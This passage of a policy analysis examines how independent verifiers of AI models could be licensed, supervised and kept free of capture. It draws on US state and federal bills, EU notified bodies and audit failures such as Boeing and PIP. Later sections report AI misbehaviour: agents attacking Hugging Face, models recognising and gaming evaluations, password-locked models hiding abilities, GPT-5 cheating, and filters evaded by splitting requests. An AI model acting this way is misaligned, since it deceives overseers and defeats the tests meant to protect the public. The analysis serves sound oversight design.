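Ohio's version of the presumption would be very hard to rebut. If Melbury had verified the chatbot for medical advice, the injured patient would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that Tarnside had done something on a specified list, such as acting recklessly, misleading the IVO, hiding a known risk or ignoring a required correction. The patient would also have to prove that this caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so if Tarnside and Melbury had both missed a problem that any competent developer would have found,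 the patient would probably lose. Minnesota's bill, as introduced, doesn't set a special standard for rebutting the presumption, so a court would probably be freer to consider ordinary carelessness.

Supporters of these presumptions can reasonably argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward. Verification costs money and may uncover embarrassing problems, so without some benefit careless developers will stay away. But the presumption makes injured people bear the losses from mistakes by a verifier they had no part in choosing. Until tests for AI risks are reliable, California's approach of letting a court weigh the audit seems fairer, although it may leave the state with designated IVOs that hardly anyone hires.

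Virginia's bill had no liability presumption, but the legislature still removed its licensing scheme. The enacted version, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, instead told the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs was feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure the relevant risks, what a framework would cost and, if it recommended one, which agency could run it. These are good questions to ask before creating a licence, and the original bill assumed favourable answers.

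### Notified bodies in the European Union

For decades, the EU has used private organisations called notified bodies to check products, and its AI Act extends this practice to some AI systems. The Act's rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The requirements for AI systems to get certificates start later, and EU institutions have moved to postpone them.

A firm becomes a notified body in four steps:

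1. Each member state names a notifying authority, a public body that assesses candidates and monitors them afterwards. It can leave the assessment to the national accreditation body, which checks the competence of testing firms in many industries.
2. The firm applies in its own country and describes which kinds of AI system it wants to assess. It includes an accreditation certificate if it has one, and otherwise must supply other evidence that it meets the requirements.
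3. If satisfied, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states.
4. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited, or two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the firm can start work.

The objection period exists because a certificate from one country is valid throughout the EU. A lenient authority in one member state could otherwise let unsafe products into all the others.

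A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors, and it may not help design or sell the systems it checks. It must also have enough in-house expertise to judge outsiders' work. It stays fully responsible for its subcontractors, as an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act, but it also needs the client's agreement before using them. A notified body must normally carry liability insurance. The FRONTIER Act would instead make an IVO immune from most claims, and insurance is much harder to buy for catastrophes caused by AI than for faulty lifts.

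Notified bodies can keep a product off the market, which none of the American verifiers could do, but they assess only a small part of AI. They check AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices and some machinery. They also check certain biometric systems, mainly where the developer has not fully followed official technical standards. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including those used for hiring or credit scoring, assess themselves.

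The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which are outside the notified-body system. If Eastmere were in the EU and Tarnside's chatbot counted as a medical device that needed an outside check, a notified body would assess the chatbot. It could refuse the certificate if the chatbot gave unreliable advice, but it would have no authority to certify or reject the Aldwick model that the chatbot runs on.

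| Scheme | Status | Who authorises the verifier | Who must use one | Legal effect of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Very large frontier developers | No protection for the developer in the verification rules |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | An audit can be evidence in court |
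| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | Attorney general | Nobody | Strong presumption against liability |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Introduced | Commissioner of commerce | Nobody | Presumption against liability |
| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted only as a study | Virginia Information Technologies Agency, in the original bill | Nobody | None in the original bill |
| EU AI Act | Designation rules in force | National notifying authorities | Makers of some high-risk systems, but not of general-purpose models | The product can go on sale if it meets the other rules |

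## How authorised bodies are supervised and how supervision fails

A licence shows that a verifier looked competent and independent when it applied. Two years later, the verifier may be partly owned by a developer, have lost its best testers, or be using tests that are useless on newer models. The authority that granted the licence has to keep checking the verifier. The pending FRONTIER Act has the fullest set of tools for this in AI, but most evidence on whether such tools work comes from older industries.

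### What a supervisor can do

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives calls for regulations that make IVOs report their sources of funding and revenue. If Melbury Assurance, the invented verifier from the previous section, earned 60% of its revenue from Aldwick, the Under Secretary of Commerce would at least know about it. IVOs would also have to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. This check is weaker because it relies on Melbury to find its own conflicts of interest.

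California's SB 813, which is now law, requires designated IVOs to describe changes in their governance and funding in an annual report, according to the statute's text on GovBuddy. A developer could therefore buy a stake in an IVO just after one report, and the state might not learn of it for almost a year.

The FRONTIER Act would require the IVO to send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. In many kinds of audit, the client sees a draft first and argues about the wording. Aldwick could still lobby Melbury in meetings, but it could not soften the finished report before the government read it. The report would also have to describe any significant limits on what Melbury was allowed to see. If Melbury later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send Aldwick and the Under Secretary a supplementary report.

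The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time, for example to reproduce Melbury's findings or to check that Aldwick had made the corrections. The bill seems to allow the Under Secretary to assign this to a different IVO, which would make it a real test of Melbury's work. Melbury and Aldwick would both have to keep the supporting material for five years, so a second team could retrace the first assessment. But the bill does not require repeat checks, and a short-staffed office might never order one.

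Liability would have very little effect, because the bill gives IVOs immunity. There is an exception for wilful misconduct, but an IVO that had followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's recommendations could not, as a matter of law, have committed it. An injured person also could not demand Melbury's internal documents until Melbury had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, which opposed the bill that became AB 1405, have asked for stronger accountability for AI auditors. In a letter quoted in a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. These groups had an interest in making auditing sound unready, but they were right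 that a profession needs some way to punish bad work.

The FRONTIER Act forbids an IVO from misrepresenting anything important in a report, but the fines in its verification rules apply only to developers. The main punishment for a dishonest IVO would be the loss of its licence.

### Revoking a verifier's licence

The bill lists findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence, and the regulations could add others:

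- The plan that the IVO submitted with its application is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the verification rules.

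Under the ground about failed models, an IVO could lose its licence even if it had not been careless. Its only defence is that it found the fault and was ignored.

Suppose Melbury warns in its June report that Aldwick's safeguards against biological weapons are weak and recommends a filter. Aldwick doesn't install it, and in September the Under Secretary finds that the model is unacceptably dangerous. To keep its licence, Melbury must show that it identified the weakness in a formal report and recommended a correction that would have been enough. It must also show that the failure came from Aldwick's refusal and not from a defect in Melbury's own work. A warning over the phone would not count. If Aldwick had installed the filter and the filter had failed, Melbury would have no defence.

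Some defence of this kind is necessary, since an IVO cannot block a release or force a developer to change anything. Without the defence, verifiers would avoid the most reckless developers, who need assessing most. But it also gives Melbury a reason to list every weakness it can think of, so that whatever goes wrong later is already in a report. A list of 200 warnings would protect Melbury's licence and make it harder for Aldwick and the government to see which ones mattered. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by making IVOs rank their findings.

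Revocation would also be difficult to use in a small market. If Melbury were one of only two licensed IVOs, revoking its licence would leave all the very large developers with the other one, which might not have enough staff. The verification rules have no grace period, so Melbury's clients would still have to retain a licensed IVO. An Under Secretary would then be tempted to overlook a lot. The regulations can cover corrective action as well as revocation, so they could allow for a warning or a deadline in less serious cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there were and how independent they seemed.

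California has left more to its officials. The Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, and these must take account of misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and anything else that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Cybersecurity matters here because a verifier may hold the secrets of several competing developers. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

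California's separate registry for AI auditors will give the state another source of information. Under AB 1405, anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle, according to CalMatters' copy of the official digest. Such reports could work better than routine paperwork, because a junior tester often knows that a manager has softened a finding long before a regulator does. The state's accountancy board will investigate complaints against licensed accountants and report back to the agency.

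### When the assessed company chooses and pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, Aldwick would choose and pay its own IVO. Suppose five developers each spend $20 million a year on verification. If Aldwick left Melbury, Melbury would lose a client that makes up a fifth of the market, and the other four developers would hear why. Even without a bribe, this can affect how Melbury's staff make close judgements, such as whether a weakness is "material", and they can get into the habit of deciding in the client's favour. Regulators call it "capture" when an assessor comes to serve the interests of the companies it assesses.

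The usual safeguard is to ban fees that depend on the result. California's law does this for IVOs. The FRONTIER Act bill does it for the annual auditors of large developers but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to regulations. The ban is useful, but it doesn't address the main problem, which is that the client decides whether to hire the same firm next year.

Simultaneous reporting helps a little, because if Aldwick dropped Melbury after a critical report, the Under Secretary would already have read it and could infer that the report was the reason. It helps much less if Melbury never writes a critical report.

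### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

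The trial ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers carried out "back-checks", returning to a random sample of plants soon after the audit to repeat the measurements.
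- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the old system's incentives caused the false reports, rather than a lack of competence.

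Emissions from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator concentrated its penalties on extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

The trial tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Gujarat later made random assignment its normal practice.

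Central payment would be the easiest to apply to AI. Very large developers could pay a levy into a public fund, and the Under Secretary could hire the verifiers. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the California committee quotes, similarly suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any single developer. A developer would lose little unless it was hoping for a lenient assessor.

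Back-checks should also work for AI, and in one respect they are easier, because a second team can run the same tests on the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

Random assignment is harder here because perhaps two or three organisations in the world can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could do roughly the same job. It can also take an assessor months to understand a developer's internal systems, and frequent rotation would waste that knowledge. The Under Secretary could instead choose the verifier for a fixed term of, say, three years, which would give Aldwick no vote in the choice and Melbury time to learn the developer's systems.

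The largest difference is in what the assessors measure. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and instruments that anyone could check. The result of a dangerous-capability test depends on how skilfully the tester questions the model, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Two honest teams could therefore disagree, so a mismatch in a back-check would be weaker evidence of dishonesty than it was in Gujarat. Bonuses for agreement might even encourage assessors to copy each other. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they feared the regulator, so honest reports on AI may change little if nobody acts on them.

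### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner. It has long delegated much of this work, and since 2009 it has let a unit of employees on Boeing's payroll approve parts of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA officials responsible for certification did not fully understand the change.

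According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation. It found that some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had failed to pass on important information. They knew, for example, that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic, but they did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees with this delegated authority who responded perceived potential "undue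 pressure". The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so the regulator itself was partly captured.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and give them safety advisers from its own staff. It must also review the assumptions behind certain critical or novel features before delegating them. Managers who interfere with the delegated employees can face civil penalties.

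In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. That risk is hard to eliminate while Boeing employs the people who check its work.

An IVO would be less exposed than Boeing's unit because its staff would work for a separate firm. The FAA's delegation to Boeing is still a warning for AI, because the agency handed over more of the work as the project went on and then lacked the staff to notice what it was missing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that governments should model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties. If they do, they should copy the FAA's post-2020 rules and keep enough of their own engineers to question a verifier's report.

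### The notified body for PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants for roughly 300,000 women worldwide. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, certified PIP's quality control system from 1997. PIP then filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

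TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. PIP's founder later admitted that his staff had hidden the evidence beforehand. The inspectors did not test the implants or check PIP's purchase records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved gel.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what duties a notified body had. In February 2017 the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations.

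The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, so they may be liable to patients if they culpably fail in their duties. It left the conditions for liability to national law, which produced different results for women with the same implants. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while an appeal court in Paris held TÜV Rheinland liable to other women in 2021.

The ruling leaves a gap, because a notified body that looks less carefully will find less evidence and so have fewer duties. EU lawmakers had already begun to close it. Since 2013 the Commission has sent experts to join national authorities when they assess notified bodies for medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of devices. Stricter supervision can slow certification, at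 least for a few years. Notified bodies had to apply for designation again under the tougher rules, fewer qualified than manufacturers needed, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines, partly because of the backlog.

An AI developer could commit much the same fraud as PIP by giving the assessor a well-behaved version of a model and selling customers a different one. Melbury could guard against this by buying access under a false name and comparing that version with the one the developer submitted, or by inspecting the servers without notice. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs timely access to systems on request, but it does not clearly require surprise checks, so the regulations should require them.

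### Assessors inside AI companies

No American developer has to hire an IVO yet, but some have invited outside assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

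Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR's terms go further in some ways. METR is funded mainly by donations, and it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept free use of AI companies' models, in the form of free tokens.

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows the uses and limits of this access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on computing power and staffing. No outsider could have made this assessment from published information.

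Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a legitimate reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted and explain which conclusions depended on it, but readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

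The FRONTIER Act would leave the public in a similar position, because developers could redact trade secrets and security details from an IVO's report. But the Under Secretary would receive the full version and could review a redaction that looked too broad, whereas no public official has a right to see what METR saw at Anthropic.

A developer could also weaken a report by delaying it. The developer may need a few weeks to fix a security hole before anyone describes it publicly, but a report delayed until after the model's release would be much less useful. Agreements with embedded assessors should therefore set a maximum delay.

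In an earlier investigation, METR relied on the company whose agents it was investigating. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators needed that much because they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied to the investigators. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

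The credits are probably the smaller worry. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months, so it could have paid the $400,000 with less than 1% of that. It would do better to pay, at least when investigating the donor. The reliance on OpenAI's model is more serious, and money alone would not fix it. METR could have a rival company's model read a sample of the same messages, though OpenAI might object to sending its internal records to a competitor.

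It is also unclear whether METR could get a licence under the FRONTIER Act. An IVO must be independent of the whole AI industry, and METR has received access and free tokens from five large developers. The regulations would need to settle whether free tokens count as funding, and should at least make verifiers report their value.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because of personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself. That may be right, but almost everyone who can test frontier models comes from the same small community, and a rule that excluded them all would leave the work to people who don't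 know how to do it. It would be more practical to stop individual evaluators from assessing companies where they have close friends or partners.

Gyges's other complaints, that METR has too few people and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, are harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic could legally end METR's access after a damaging report, though doing so would hurt its reputation somewhat.

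## How a licence is decided, conditioned and renewed

Under a licensing law, an authority would weigh the verifier's report with other evidence, decide whether the model may go on sale, and set conditions that it could check later. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed process for this, adapted mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The process would cover models that take more than 10^26 operations to train.

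### Permission to train

Suppose Aldwick plans a model that will take 5 × 10^26 operations to train. It reports the plan to the regulator and applies for permission to start training. The application describes the model's design and data, the training timetable, the planned release, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. Aldwick must also predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training. A board of officials and independent machine-learning experts checks all this before Aldwick can begin.

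The predictions are the most original part of the scheme. If Aldwick predicts that the half-trained model will solve 40% to 50% of a set of hacking problems and it solves 62%, Aldwick must revise its later predictions. If the new ones are much higher, it must also tighten security. The board could pause training in an extreme case, such as when a model only a third of the way through training already matches the best in the world. Aldwick has good reason to predict accurately, because guessing too high means paying for unnecessary precautions and guessing too low risks a pause. *Certified Safe* concedes that current forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

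During training, the regulator and Aldwick also write two documents, one listing the requirements that the finished model must meet and the other listing the experiments that will test whether it does. Aircraft requirements can be extremely specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, and *Certified Safe* does not attempt one. It suggests starting with broader principles and making them more precise as regulators gain experience.

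### The safety case

A single test can show whether a model meets some requirements. Others, such as a rule that the model must not help anyone make a biological weapon, need a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write them for railways, submarines and air traffic control, often as a tree with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

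Aldwick's main claim might be that renting out the model will not help a novice make a pathogen. It could support this with three smaller claims:

- A filter blocks dangerous requests. Hired experts tried 300 times to get past it and failed every time.
- Monitoring catches people who do get past the filter. In a trial, it caught 95% of them.
- Thieves cannot take the model and run it without the filter. A security firm tried to break in and failed.

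An examiner can then challenge each step. A filter that let through 1% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 attempts, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. The result therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. To support a rate below one in 10,000, Aldwick would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them blocked. Even that would cover only the kinds of attack that the experts thought of.

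The examiner should also ask whether the safeguards could fail together. If the filter misses 1% of attacks, the monitoring misses 5%, and these failures are unrelated, one attack in 2,000 gets past both. But if attackers can fool both by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, as many as one in 100 could succeed.

### The decision and its conditions

After training, Aldwick runs the agreed experiments and submits each result as it becomes available. The regulator repeats a sample of the experiments, with full access to the model's weights. *Certified Safe* recommends keeping the choice of sample secret, so that a dishonest developer can't fake only the results that nobody will check. The regulator may also run its own private tests.

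If the model fails a requirement, Aldwick can supply more evidence, retrain the model or ask for a narrower licence. Retraining would mean repeating many of the tests, so a narrower licence will often be more attractive. For example, the model might be safe enough when customers can only ask it questions, but not when they can train it further. Aldwick could agree not to offer further training and get its licence sooner. Tarnside then couldn't train the model on nursing advice, even though its own plans were harmless.

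The licence would list the permitted kinds of deployment and make all others illegal. It could also require outside monitoring, an emergency shutdown procedure and certain security measures. A second document would require Aldwick, after release, to report incidents, accept inspections and help retest the model with the latest techniques.

Aldwick would also have to notify the regulator before training the model further to fix a safety problem. The regulator could repeat some tests, but the model would normally stay available. This is sensible, since taking a model offline for every repair would discourage repairs.

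A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. The pending FRONTIER Act does not license releases, but its definition of "substantial modification" is useful here. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the term means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The definition is rather circular, because a developer has to know whether an assessment is necessary to tell whether the change counts. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

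### Who has to prove what

In American aviation, medicine and nuclear power, the applicant bears the burden of proof.

| Product | What the applicant must show | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| New type of aircraft | The design meets every listed requirement | Normally until the FAA suspends or revokes it |
| New drug | The drug is safe and effective for its stated use | Until the regulator withdraws it |
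| Nuclear power plant | There is reasonable assurance that it will not endanger the public | Up to 40 years, with renewals of up to 20 |

Deadlines can weaken this burden. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had tested its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety, but a drug could still go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. In 1962 Congress gave the agency 180 days, made companies prove that their drugs worked and banned the sale of new drugs without the agency's approval.

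AI licensing could instead split the burden of proof, as in the AI Commissioner example, where Aldwick supplies the evidence and the Commissioner must justify any refusal. If experts are evenly divided on whether Aldwick's safeguards work, the model can go on sale under the split burden, whereas the approach used for drugs would keep it off the market.

### How safe is safe enough?

An authority could set a fixed ceiling on risk. The FAA does this for commercial space launches, where debris, toxic gas and blast must cause no more than one expected casualty per 10,000 launches, on average. A ceiling is clear and treats every applicant alike, but it would be harder to apply to AI. Engineers can calculate where the pieces of a rocket are likely to land, while nobody has an equally reliable way to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a disaster.

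Smith would make licences depend partly on verified evaluations at regular intervals during training, before release and after it. Officials can easily check whether a developer ran these evaluations, but the developer could complete every step and still have a dangerous model. Smith therefore suggests that developers should also have to demonstrate safe behaviour and fix the problems they find.

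A licensing authority could also borrow the test that the FRONTIER Act sets for verifiers, that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One way to write it is:

q × B > p × L

Here B is the value of the benefits, q is the chance that they materialise, L is the loss from a catastrophe and p is the chance of that catastrophe. Suppose Aldwick's model has an 80% chance of producing $25 billion of benefits, so the left side is $20 billion. The catastrophe would cost $1 trillion.

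| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Expected loss (p × L) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $15 billion | Passes by $5 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | Fails, because the two sides are equal |
| 2.5% | $25 billion | Fails by $5 billion |

A difference of one percentage point reverses the decision, and nobody can estimate these chances that precisely. If reasonable experts gave figures between 0.5% and 5%, the expected loss would range from $5 billion to $50 billion. The authority would need another rule to decide which estimate to use. Choosing the highest credible estimate would be cautious, but applicants would then dispute which experts were credible. The bill also provides no method for converting deaths into dollars, so two verifiers with the same forecasts could reach opposite results.

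The test also allows very large risks if the benefits are large enough. A model certain to produce $500 billion of benefits would pass even if it had a 40% chance of causing the trillion-dollar catastrophe. Few people would accept that, especially if most of the benefits went to other people.

A combination would work better. The authority could set a ceiling on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and require developers below it to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that *Certified Safe* also discusses. The ceiling would still depend on uncertain estimates, but a developer below it would have to adopt a cheap, effective safeguard even if its model already passed the cost-benefit test.

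### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score

In January 2026, Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposed turning this kind of judgement into a score. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score would apply to a particular use in a particular place, such as Eastmere Hospital's chatbot, instead of to a model in general. It has five dimensions, each marked from 0 to 100:

- **Risk**: how likely and how severe the harm from the system could be
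- **Alignment**: how well it follows human goals, professional norms and the law
- **Externality**: its effects on third parties, including discrimination and lost jobs
- **Control**: how reliably people can override it or shut it down
- **Auditability**: how complete and trustworthy its records are

The system's score must reach a threshold in every dimension, so a high score for alignment cannot make up for poor control, such as a broken off-switch. For safety-critical uses, the bottom of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 in every dimension and the chatbot scores 88, 90, 85, 84 and 92. If the 84 is for control and its margin of error runs from 78 to 90, the chatbot fails for safety-critical uses because 78 is below the threshold.

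The result can be approval, approval with conditions or denial. An approved system gets a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. Insurers and hospitals could check the certificate automatically, and the authority could revoke it.

Requiring a pass in every dimension is a good idea because an average can hide a fatal weakness. But Saparning calls the proposal a "blueprint" and reports no trial on real systems, so there is no evidence that high-scoring systems cause less harm or that two assessors would give the same marks. The paper does not explain how to convert test results into a score such as 84. The risk score is also easy to misread, because the paper defines risk as expected harm but requires a high mark to pass.

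Saparning relies heavily on cryptography to prevent fraud. Cryptography can show that nobody altered a document after submission, but not that the document was true. A manufacturer like PIP, which hid its industrial silicone from inspectors, could submit false records that pass the cryptographic checks.

### What a passed test is worth

All these methods depend on tests, which can prove the presence of a dangerous ability more easily than its absence. If Aldwick's testers fail to get help with a weapon, the model may be unable to help, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. New techniques can also improve a model after its release. *Certified Safe* gives the example of prompting models to reason step by step, which immediately made sufficiently capable existing models better at many tasks.

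A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models have become far more capable since. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

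A developer could also hide an ability deliberately. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password. An authority would therefore have to check that the model it tested was the one produced by the supervised training run, and that the developer had not hidden any of its abilities.

Evaluators have some ways to look for deception. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but also revealed many cases of cheating. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acts as it does, and a developer applying for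 a licence would have an incentive to give reassuring answers.

A licensing authority should expect that more access to a developer's confidential evidence won't always resolve its uncertainty. In its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

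Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to list. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Regulators will often learn about a new danger from an incident like this, which is a good reason to let them add requirements quickly.

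An authority should give a failed test much more weight than a passed one. It could also license a release in stages, starting with a few thousand vetted users and expanding if monitoring finds no serious problems. This provides evidence from real use, where there are fewer signs of a test for a model to detect. Staged licensing would not work for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back published weights.

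### Delay and the length of a licence

METR tracks progress using a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

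| Period | Growth in task length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | The maximum early access under the US voluntary framework |
| Six months | 3.2 times | The longest gap between verifiers' reports under the FRONTIER Act |
| One year | 10 times | A yearly licence |
| Three years | About 1,000 times | The term for verifiers in an early version of California's SB 813 |

The three-year figure assumes that the pace holds, and it may not. The pace has changed recently. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which implies growth of about seven times a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time behind the three-year figure would put yearly growth between about 8 and 13 times. The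 time horizons are less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The length of software task a model can complete is also only a rough guide to danger, since a model can get better at programming without getting better at biology.

A 30-day review does fairly little harm by this measure. A six-month review does much more, because a model that was at the frontier when Aldwick applied could be well behind foreign rivals by the time customers get it. If all developers had to wait six months but could use their new models internally, their own staff would have models with roughly three times the time horizon of the public's. Licensing only public release could therefore widen the gap between AI companies and everyone else.

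How long a licence should last depends on what it covers. A licence for one fixed version of a model could reasonably last a year, with earlier reassessment after an incident or a substantial modification. A fixed version does not become much more capable within a year, although people may find better ways to use it.

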